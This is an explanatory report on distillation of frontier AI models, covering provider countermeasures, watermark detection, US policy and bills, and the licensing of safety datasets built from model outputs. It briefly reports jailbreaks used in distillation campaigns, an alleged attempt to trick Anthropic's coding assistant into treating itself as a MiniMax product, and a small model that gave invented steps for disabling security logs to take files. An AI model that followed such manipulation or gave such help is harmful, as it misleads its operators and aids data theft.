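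Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign. It tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts, because banning them one at a time achieves little. Even after it closed nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon resumed through others.

Since then Anthropic has added identity checks. It can demand verification when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. A researcher in China or Iran who studies Claude's refusals could therefore lose access without having trained a model.

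Other measures make the outputs less useful for distillation. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, and Google does the same with Gemini, because a student model learns less from a summary. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. This may inconvenience red-teamers, who often edit earlier messages to see how a model's answer changes.

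Google has gone further, with real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance". It does not explain how they work. If they alter the answers, a research group flagged by mistake might publish a dataset of answers that ordinary users would never receive, with no way of knowing. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards with a similar purpose that will not make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

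The clearest evidence that obstacles to distillation can work comes from Zhipu. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. So a provider can protect its own model but push the copying onto a competitor's.

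Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now exchange information on preventing distillation, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. Sharing can help because the campaigns overlap. For example, some accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. CNAS points out that privacy and legal constraints still keep the companies from sharing live customer data.

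### Watermarks

Account records show who requested an output but not how it was used. A watermark is meant to leave a trace in a student model trained on that output. In the best-known scheme, the provider's software uses the last few tokens as a seed to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a small constant to the logit of every green token before the model picks the next token. Readers don't notice the change, but the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

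A student trained on enough of this text acquires the same preferences. To test for them, the provider gives the student unrelated prompts, counts the green tokens in its answers and calculates

$$z=\frac{|s|_G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Here $|s|_G$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the usual size of a chance fluctuation.

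Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student writes 1,000 tokens. An unmarked model should produce about 500 green tokens, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{250}\approx 15.8$. With 520 green tokens, $z=20/15.8\approx 1.3$, and an unmarked model would score at least that high about one time in ten. With 600, $z=100/15.8\approx 6.3$, which would happen by chance about once in eight billion tests. Running the test requires knowing how the provider makes the lists, but not access to the student's training data or weights.

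Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs marked with the simplest version of the scheme, in which the lists never change. In 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the probability of seeing so strong a watermark signal by chance was typically about $10^{-28}$, compared with 0.58 for an unmarked student. SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, gave about $10^{-5}$ in its simplest version.

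These results came from favourable conditions. The inherited mark weakened rapidly when the lists depended on more of the preceding text. Once they depended on the previous three tokens, neither scheme left a detectable mark even in a million tokens. Pan and colleagues also found that a developer can remove an inherited mark with little loss of quality. A missing watermark is therefore almost no evidence of where a student's training data came from.

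Watermarks are hard to detect in refusals. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is only about ten tokens long, and even if all ten were green, $z$ would be just 3.2. Ten thousand copies would add little evidence, because the same tokens are green each time. A label such as "violence, 0.8" leaves the model hardly any choice of words. Long critiques and explanations carry a watermark much better, but safety datasets often mix several teachers, and Pan and colleagues found that different teachers' watermarks can interfere with each other in the student.

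A positive test would show that the student had learned from marked text, but not who obtained that text. A startup that trained on a public dataset would test positive just like the customer who broke the terms to collect it. A developer could also test positive if its web data happened to include enough of Gemini's writing. A provider suing for breach of contract would still need account records to identify the customer. Anthropic's accusations rest on such records rather than on watermarks.

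### Researchers and publishers of safety data

No provider is publicly known to have sued or banned a named academic group, or the publisher of a safety dataset, for training on model outputs or sharing them. OpenAI and Google have come close to accusing academics. In a memo quoted by Mahmood, OpenAI described suspicious behaviour by "several major Chinese LLM providers and some university research lab[s]". Google said it had disrupted extraction attempts by researchers. Neither company identified the researchers, and Google did not say whether they worked at universities.

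Interconnects describes the competing-model clause as "largely" unenforced. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, knew of only one prominent case before the Chinese ones in which a provider had restricted a company's accounts. Lambert helps build the Olmo models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and openly says that the institute distilled them from a mix of open and closed models. He is therefore well placed to know what providers tolerate, but he also has a stake in their continuing to tolerate it. Quieter actions may have escaped notice, because providers rarely announce account bans and a research group that lost its access might not publicize it.

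Anthropic defines illicit distillation as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. A university group that collects 10,000 refusals under its own name would not meet this definition, even if it later broke the terms by training a chatbot on the refusals. Google's definition is broader and treats any distillation from Gemini without permission as a violation.

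Measures against distillation already affect academics. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes, because distillers had often used these routes to set up false accounts. Safety researchers use the same programmes to access Claude.

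## Government measures against distillation

American providers can rarely collect on a contract claim they win against a company in China, so they took their complaints to the federal government. OpenAI wrote to a House committee about DeepSeek in February 2026. By the end of April, the White House had issued a memorandum on distillation, and another House committee had approved a bill to punish it.

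Officials justify this on national security grounds. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the bill, lists their reasons: foreign competitors get the results of American research without a comparable investment, the capabilities may end up in military and intelligence systems, and the retrained models may lack safeguards. None of these harms depends on a breach of contract, but officials need a way to tell distillers from ordinary customers, and they have mostly used the companies' terms of service to do it.

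### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies. According to Asia Times, he wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running coordinated campaigns to distil American frontier models through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks. Defense One (2026) noted that he named no companies.

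Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises the four commitments in NSTM-4. The government will tell AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices for detecting and countering distillation, and "explore measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The last commitment specifies no penalty. The Next Web noted that the memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The law and security site Lawfare found the promised actions underwhelming, and the think tank IAPS argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the White House should have linked distillation to China's access to advanced chips.

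Kratsios also makes a safety argument in NSTM-4. He accepts that distilled models do not fully match the originals, but warns that distillers can remove security protocols, as well as mechanisms meant to keep answers ideologically neutral and truthful.

NSTM-4 identifies forbidden distillation by its industrial scale, its foreign origin and its use of proxies and jailbreaks. A university that publishes 10,000 Claude refusals collected under its own name has none of these features, unless it jailbroke the model to get some of the answers. The memorandum is addressed to federal agencies, so it imposes no duties on researchers. Researchers in China come closer to fitting its description, because Anthropic does not sell Claude there. Lawfare reports that professors, students and hobbyists use the same "transfer stations" as companies that distil. These services hide where a request comes from.

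A presidential memorandum in June told the defence secretary and the NSA's director to work with companies to prevent the theft or copying of advanced models, according to Government Executive (2026). In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

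The NSA, CISA and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

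Among the new details, the agencies say that the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and test the answers for signs that a provider has tampered with them. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding assistant into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used but gives no evidence for the lists, parts of which look wrong. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the distillation dates would be wrong.

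The agencies distinguish the abuse from ordinary distillation by scale, concealment and breach of terms. Moonshot's list includes GPT-OSS 20B, which doesn't belong there on the breach-of-terms test because its Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict its outputs. Using it may well have been part of a larger campaign.

The agencies recommend that American AI companies look for suspicious prompts, accounts and usage patterns, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with other model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. One warning sign is a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance. A doctoral student who opens an account and sends 10,000 risky prompts the same afternoon would match this description.

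The advisory has no legal force, and nothing in it concerns publishing a dataset.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later, by 43 votes to 0 according to the bill-tracking site The Lobby. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill. It will lapse if it is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

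The bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities have extracted capabilities from American models. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, those entities would go on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and could face export restrictions and blocking sanctions, which freeze a target's assets and ban dealings with it. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), expects the bill to affect very few additional people and entities. It estimates that the bill's reports and the sharing of threat information would cost $35 million through 2031.

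The definition of a "model extraction attack" decides who is at risk. In the text as introduced, published by the U.S. House of Representatives as *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), it means extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

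- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It relies on fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms that specifically ban using the outputs to train or improve another model.

The third condition makes a federal definition depend on a provider's private terms. The bill excludes training that complies with those terms or has the owner's express permission, but it has no separate exception for research.

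Suppose a university in Amsterdam opens an ordinary account, collects 10,000 Claude refusals and fine-tunes a chatbot on them. Anthropic's terms forbid this, so the third condition applies even though the university used its real name. The Netherlands is not a "country of concern" under the bill, but the university would still be an "entity of concern", because that term covers any foreign person who conducts such an attack. A university in Boston that did the same would fall outside the bill's assessment and sanctions, which cover only foreign persons.

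Publishing the refusals is harder to classify. If the Amsterdam group collected them to measure how often Claude declines, it did not query the model for training purposes. Collecting them so that other developers could train safer models would arguably count as querying for training, since the bill does not require the querier to do the training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries and their concentration on a particular capability. Ten thousand prompts about refusals, all built from one template, could look like a training set whatever the group intended. Written permission from the provider would settle the matter, as would using an open-weight model, which the bill does not cover.

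A startup in Beijing that downloads the published data has not queried the American model, so on a plain reading of the bill it has committed no attack. The bill would therefore treat the publisher more severely than the company that trains a commercial chatbot on the publisher's data. This is probably an oversight, and a court or agency might close the gap by reading "extracting" more broadly.

Unnamed experts in 何's article object to the bill's reliance on terms of service, which vary between companies and can change often. Under the bill as introduced, a Canadian group that trained a spam filter on a model's labels could be an attacker if the labels came from Claude, whose Usage Policy requires authorisation for training any model, but not if they came from OpenAI's API and the filter stayed in-house. The experts propose that the definition require both deliberate account fraud and systematic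 extraction. This would exclude the Amsterdam group but still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. They want a public summary of the evidence behind each name on the list, so that the government does not simply repeat what the companies tell it. The errors in the September advisory make this demand reasonable. The committee amended the bill before approving it, so the full House would vote on somewhat different wording.

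### A bill for voluntary standards

Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, announced a milder proposal in October. Their AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. As Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the sharing among developers of open models.

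This leaves the hardest question to technical staff, who could at least consult researchers before answering it. The standards themselves would carry no penalties, but providers might adopt them as a checklist for closing accounts, and the definition would then still matter to researchers. The bill appeared only in October, so it has little time left in this Congress.

### Entity List, sanctions and chips

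The Commerce Department can act against a distiller under existing law by adding it to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American suppliers may not sell controlled goods or technology to without a licence, which is hard to get. In *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security cites its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to list foreign persons that threaten national security or foreign policy. Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but would not directly stop anyone from sending prompts to Claude.

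The government has been reluctant to use this power. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. Officials also accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, so that listing would not have been only about distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October Commerce had listed no company over distillation. The Bureau has also suspended, until 10 January 2027, a rule that extends the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies.

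On 24 November the US Commerce Department added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions to its export blacklist, along with six companies tied to the data-centre firm Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the listings to suspected diversion of AI chips to China, which is separate from Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to fight the listing, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

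Five days earlier, a Commerce rule had taken effect requiring licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule applies whether or not a company distils. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Z.AI has delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and thought the computing rule could push the release into 2027. If the source is right, the providers' own defences slowed at least one accused company before any government penalty did.

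These rules have little effect on open safety data. American export controls generally exclude information that is already public, so a group that posts refusals on an open website does not need a licence just because a listed company might download them. Sending an unpublished file to a listed company might require a licence. Blocking sanctions would be more restrictive, because they would bar American researchers from joint projects with a sanctioned lab.

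### Antitrust limits on sharing information

NSTM-4 and the September advisory both ask competing companies to cooperate, which raises a problem under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may tell each other which IP addresses and payment patterns they associate with false accounts, as long as each decides for itself what to do. If they agreed to refuse a particular customer, that customer could allege a group boycott. Exchanging prices or product plans as part of security cooperation would be even riskier.

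In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such sharing from antitrust law, but it does not count conduct as a cybersecurity threat if the conduct consists solely of breaking consumer terms of service. Running a network of fake accounts probably involves more than that. A student who trains a model on answers from a personal subscription may only be breaking the terms, so the companies could not safely rely on the exemption to share that student's details.

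A White House memorandum cannot exempt companies from antitrust law when they share threat information with rivals, because only Congress can create such an exemption. H.R. 8283 would ease this problem by having the Commerce Department collect the information and pass it to the owners of American models, so that rivals share less of it directly.

### China's response and America's allies

The Chinese Foreign Ministry issued a general denial in April but did not address whether breaking an American company's terms should concern a foreign government. Beijing would have a stronger argument there, because the United States is proposing to punish foreign companies for conduct that American courts have never ruled unlawful.

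The copyright suits against American developers also weaken the charge of theft. Harrigan told Johnson he fears instead that Chinese companies will stay six to twelve months behind at 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake American companies if the US market falters.

The September advisory calls for sharing information with allied nations, and H.R. 8283 would require a diplomatic strategy for enlisting their help, but only American agencies signed the advisory. In the EU and the UK, a dataset publisher still has to deal with contract law, copyright and database rights. If H.R. 8283 passed in its original form, a European publisher would also have to consider American sanctions, unlike an American publisher of the same file.

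## Licences on open safety datasets that contain model outputs

A licence on a dataset of refusals, harm labels or preference ratings passes on only the rights that its publisher holds. It cannot release anyone from a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, and it has little effect on text that a model wrote, because probably nobody holds copyright in it. Most dataset developers nevertheless seem to assume that they alone own their data, as Mahari, Chen and colleagues observe in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023).

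### Which licences publishers choose

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. The very permissive MIT licence is the most common, with 58 datasets. Another 23 use Apache 2.0, and 43 use a version of the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which requires users to credit the source. Fifteen datasets forbid commercial use under the CC BY-NC variant, and 15 specify no licence. These counts add up to more than 144 unless the 43 include the non-commercial datasets, in which case 109 datasets, about three quarters, allow commercial use.

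Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consist of prompts or questions generated entirely by language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. The 21 do not include datasets that pair human prompts with model-written answers.

Publishers intended 112 of the 144 datasets only for testing models, and six consist of good example conversations made for training. A ban on training hardly applies to testing a model on published questions. But a growing share of new datasets reuse older data. In 2024, 34 of 59 new datasets took some or all of their rows from older ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. QHarm, a set of harmful questions, comes entirely from data Anthropic published. A row collected for testing can therefore end up in a training set, under a licence chosen by someone who never dealt with the model provider.

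The problem is more common in general fine-tuning data. Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections and found that publishers had used OpenAI's models to annotate about 12% of them. Of the datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use, 45.5% were synthetic, compared with 12.8% of those open to commercial use. The gap is partly due to the researchers treating OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence, though they noted that the terms are a contract and may not bind third parties.

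The table below lists three safety datasets and three general instruction datasets, which teach a model to follow requests. The instruction datasets are included because they show how terms change when someone adapts the data.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, made WildGuardMix to train WildGuard, a filter that detects harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. The paper *WildGuard* promised to release the data under CC BY 4.0. Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024) also apply to its datasets, which they describe as intended for research and education. *ai safety datasets*, a list by the security company Mindgard, gives the licences of the Nvidia set and Do Not Answer. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) give the licences of the instruction datasets in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, a report on a new Tamil language model.

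| Dataset | Contents | Licence | Other conditions or conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (Ai2) | About 92,000 labelled examples. People annotated the 5,299 test items. | CC BY 4.0, as promised in the paper | Ai2's guidelines on responsible use |
| Aegis 2.0 (Nvidia) | 33,416 annotated exchanges between people and language models | CC BY 4.0 | None in Mindgard's list |
| Do Not Answer | Prompts that a responsible model should refuse | Apache 2.0 | None in Mindgard's list |
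| Alpaca (Stanford) | About 52,000 instructions with answers, generated partly through a commercial API | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Its creators ask that people use models trained on it only for research |
| Tamil Alpaca | A Tamil translation of Alpaca, made with frontier models | GPL-3.0, which allows commercial use | Conflicts with the original's ban on commercial use |
| Tamil Orca | Tamil instruction data made with frontier models | Apache 2.0 | The licence field does not cover the frontier providers' terms |

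Mindgard's entry for Aegis 2.0 gives the dataset's size, purpose and licence, but not which model wrote the answers or whether a model assigned any of the labels. A developer choosing data from such a list could not tell whose terms of service to check.

### How licence labels go missing

Mahari and colleagues compared the licence labels on three websites with what the datasets' creators had written. GitHub showed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70%, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and data, for 69%. After the researchers checked the papers and repositories, only 31% still had no licence. By their count, the websites' labels were also too permissive in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Contributors had often applied a repository's code licence to the data.

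A dataset may have the correct licence label but lack the documents the licence requires. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences and found that 96.5% lacked the licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a notice. Among models trained on datasets that had both, 27.59% kept the notice.

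The researchers warn that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence, so that ordinary copyright applies again. This matters for human-written prompts, but much less for a file of unedited model refusals, which probably has no copyright protection and no copyright holder to name in the notice.

A companion audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains that run from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item has no declared licence. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but every category of licence that imposes real obligations survived in fewer than 7%. Share-alike terms, which require adaptations to keep the same licence, survived in 739 of 15,678 cases. The image dataset wukong100m forbids commercial use and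 derivatives, but none of the 89 models trained on it is labelled with those restrictions.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

These figures are better evidence of lost licence information than of lawbreaking. No court has settled whether a model is an adaptation of its training data, which determines whether the model has to keep the data's licence. The sample is also selective, because only about 7% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. A few popular datasets appear in thousands of chains, and the top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounts for 89.5% of the steps from a dataset with no licence to a model with a definite one.

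A more basic limit for model outputs is that the audit's seven licence categories do not include a provider's terms of service. The audit would therefore count a file of Claude refusals labelled "MIT" as permissive, and would record a success if that label reached the final application.

The researchers also disagree about datasets with no licence, which make up 15 of the 144 safety datasets. The 2026 audit treats a missing licence as a warning, because the creator keeps all rights by default. Mahari and colleagues think that such a dataset imposes no conditions, so developers can often treat it as open to commercial use, depending on the country and their tolerance for risk. In the United States, that advice is probably sound for model-written refusals but risky for the human-written prompts stored with them.

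### Open licences with no mention of the provider

Many publishers put only an MIT, Apache or CC BY licence on model outputs. The licence gives clear permission to use the parts that people wrote and covers whatever thin copyright exists in the selection of rows. That may be all a startup needs if it has no account with the model provider, since a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

The licence does not change the publisher's own obligations. A group that promised Anthropic not to help others train competing models is still bound by that promise after choosing MIT. The licence also does not release a downloader who is an Anthropic customer from Anthropic's Usage Policy, though that downloader may see "MIT" and assume there is nothing else to check. If a dispute follows, the publisher will rarely have to compensate anyone, because these licences disclaim all warranties.

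Mahari and colleagues consider whether publishing such data breaches the provider's terms. Publishing a dataset annotated with OpenAI's models does not compete with OpenAI, but it is foreseeable that third parties will use the dataset to build models that do. The researchers leave the question open, saying that the publisher may be in breach of contract and that a claim against the third parties would be harder. The foreseeability argument is stronger against Anthropic's customers than against OpenAI's, because only Anthropic expressly forbids supporting someone else's attempt to build a competing model.

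Model developers do the same. The coding model WizardCoder had a licence that allowed commercial use, although its developers had trained it on data from OpenAI. Mahari and colleagues cite it as an example of a release that appears to contradict the terms covering its training data.

### Non-commercial licences

A non-commercial licence, such as the one on Alpaca, is a public statement that the publisher does not want the data used in a product. The publisher can also cite it as some evidence that it was not trying to supply the model provider's competitors.

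Non-commercial licences match providers' terms poorly, because providers mostly forbid competition rather than commercial use. For example, a volunteer group that trains a free chatbot on the data complies with the licence but may well compete with OpenAI. A bank that trains an internal filter for abusive messages breaks the licence, even though it doesn't compete with AI companies and the provider would have allowed the use.

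The non-commercial restriction also has little legal force over the text it is mainly meant to cover. Creative Commons licences impose no conditions on uses that would be lawful without them. If nobody owns the copyright in a model's refusal, a company can copy it for profit without the licence, though it still needs permission for the prompts. The restriction also tends to get lost when datasets are adapted. The licence changed from CC BY-NC to GPL-3.0 when Alpaca was translated into Tamil, so anyone who found only the Tamil version would have thought commercial use was allowed.

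### Open licences with a warning

Some publishers choose an open licence and add a notice that other parties' terms may apply to some of the material. A company's lawyers can then look up the model provider's terms, and a developer can filter out the affected rows if the notice identifies them.

A notice cannot bind its readers. The Apache licence requires people who redistribute a work to pass on the attribution notices in its NOTICE file, but it also states that the file is informational and does not modify the licence. Many warnings will not reach the people who use models trained on the data, because about three in four models are released without the notices of their training datasets.

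Ai2's model card for WildGuard lists the licence as Apache 2.0, but users must accept Ai2's guidelines, give their name, organisation and country, and agree to use the model for research before downloading it. Unlike a notice, this creates an agreement between Ai2 and each person who downloads the model. The research condition is hard to reconcile with the Apache licence, which allows any use, including commercial use. The licence also allows users to repost the model elsewhere under Apache 2.0, and people who download that copy will have no agreement with Ai2.

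A publisher of safety data could use the same kind of form to bar people from training competing chatbots on the refusals in the data. This would be the strongest available measure, but it would make the data less open. It would also have the weaknesses of the provider's own clause, because it would use a contract to restrict text that nobody owns.

### Keeping frontier models out of the answers

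Kumaresan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem when they made the training data for Agaram, a chat model with 2.5 billion parameters that they released under Apache 2.0 in October 2026. Their rules allowed Claude, Codex, GPT and Gemini to help plan the work, write code and write the user's side of training conversations. The assistant's replies had to come from open-weight models, scripted templates or human translators. Google's Gemma-4-31B wrote most of the generated replies.

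The rule makes technical sense because fine-tuning trains a model to write only the replies. Agaram learns to produce Gemma's sentences, and the frontier model's questions serve only as context. A question can still influence what Agaram learns, since it determines the subject of the reply.

The rule only partly solves the legal problem. It fits one reading of Anthropic's help page, where Anthropic objects to outputs as "training targets", because a user's question is not a target. But a question written by Codex is still an output, and OpenAI's clause covers any use of outputs to develop a competing model. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid accessing Claude to build a competing product, which could also cover using Claude for planning and code. A small Tamil model probably does not compete with Claude in any way Anthropic would care about, but a team building a larger general chatbot by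 the same rule could be less sure of that.

An audit of an earlier version of the model shows that the rule is hard to follow. Frontier models had written the user's side of 1,056 conversations, which the rule allowed. But Claude had also rewritten 37 lines, including some of the answers, in a set of 122 fixed questions and answers about the model's identity. The team left that set out of the released model's fine-tuning data.

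The other gap came from public data. The last stage of pretraining included all of Tamil Alpaca and Tamil Orca, which other people had made with frontier models. Pretraining normally teaches a model to predict all of its training text, so the distinction between questions and answers gives little protection at that stage. Neither dataset is in the fine-tuning data, but the released model comes from that pretraining run.

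The team also had licensing trouble with tools that turn scanned books into text. Under the licence for Bodhan AI's indic-ocr model, a model trained substantially on the tool's output counts as a derivative. Sarvam AI, whose service converted 358 books, restricts training on its output without written permission. Text from the two tools made up 0.27% of the tokens in the main stage of pretraining and 0.89% in the final stage, or roughly 175 million of 50 billion in total. The team asked both companies for permission but had not received it from either by 26 October 2026.

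Kumaresan and colleagues separate these two problems from Alpaca's. Alpaca's terms are a copyright licence, which the team argues does not carry over to Agaram because the trained model neither copies nor adapts the data. They acknowledge that this argument is unsettled and does not resolve conditions attached to using a tool. The team was Sarvam's customer, so it cannot argue that it never agreed to the terms. Bodhan's condition may be easier to satisfy, since a fraction of one percent is hard to call substantial.

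The team chose Apache 2.0 anyway, listed the material in a NOTICE file and is seeking legal review. The model is open, but the team did not release its training corpus because some of the sources do not allow redistribution, so outsiders cannot reuse or check the data.

Using only open-weight teachers did not produce reliable refusals. In a test, the released model agreed to explain how to disable an office laptop's security logs for someone who wanted to take files, then listed invented steps. An earlier version had also answered this request, despite 47 training examples of refusals for that scenario. The team did not try refusals written by a frontier model, so it is unclear whether the open-weight rule made the model less safe.

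### A release of 10,000 rows

Suppose a university group hires red-teamers to write 10,000 prompts. Claude refuses 4,000 of them. The other 6,000 are harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and GPT-OSS 20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, answers them. A proprietary OpenAI model, accessed through the API, then gives each prompt a harm category and a score. The group wants to publish everything.

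| Part | What the group may license | What it should disclose | What a trainer takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human prompts | Whatever the writers created, if they transferred their rights to the group. CC BY 4.0 would suit. | Who wrote the prompts, and the source and licence of any taken from older datasets | A duty to credit the group |
| 4,000 Claude refusals | Only the wording that people changed. The group can waive any other rights it might hold abroad. | Claude's exact version, the dates, the type of account, the edits, and the terms that applied | Probably nothing, unless the trainer is an Anthropic customer, who needs authorisation |
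| 10,000 OpenAI labels | Nothing. A category and a number are too short for copyright. | The model, the labelling instructions, and how many labels people checked | Little contractual risk, but any mistakes in the labels |
| 6,000 GPT-OSS answers | Nothing beyond human edits. The model's Apache licence does not restrict its outputs. | The exact model and version | Only the ordinary checks for copied text |

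Most of these disclosures are good practice rather than legal duties, though Microsoft Azure's terms would require one of them if the group had bought the labelling there.

The group's licence matters most for the prompts. Freelancers usually keep the copyright in what they write unless they sign it over, so the group needs to check its contracts before it licenses anything. A company that ignored the licence on the longer, more original prompts would have a weak fair use defence. Mahari and colleagues point out that fair use is less likely to cover data created solely to train models, because training on it serves its original purpose.

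The group's description of the refusals on the dataset card could matter more than the licence. If the card recommended them for building a chatbot, Anthropic could more easily accuse the group of supporting someone's training. The group itself needs permission to fine-tune a chat model on the refusals, whatever licence it gives everyone else.

The labels matter little legally, but they can make the whole file harder to use. Every row has an OpenAI label, so a cautious company that excludes rows containing proprietary output would lose all 10,000. If the group puts the labels and the refusals in separate files, the company can keep 6,000 prompts with open-weight answers. This works only if the group did not use the labels to choose the rows. If it dropped every prompt that scored below 0.3, for example, the OpenAI model's scores helped determine which rows remain, even in files without the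 labels, and the group should disclose that too.

Trainers also need the labels to be accurate. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that generated data inherits the failures of the model that produced it, including labels that do not match the content, and that these errors can spread to the student model. If people have checked 500 of the labels, publishing the error rate they found would help a trainer more than any licence.

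One licence label for the whole release would be misleading. "CC BY 4.0" would suggest that the group can license the refusals, while "other" would discourage people from using prompts that are freely available. It would be clearer to release the prompts and GPT-OSS answers under CC BY 4.0, and to release the refusals and labels separately with a short notice about Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. The group should also add a column naming the model that wrote each answer, because someone who merges the files into a larger collection may lose the notice but will probably keep the column.

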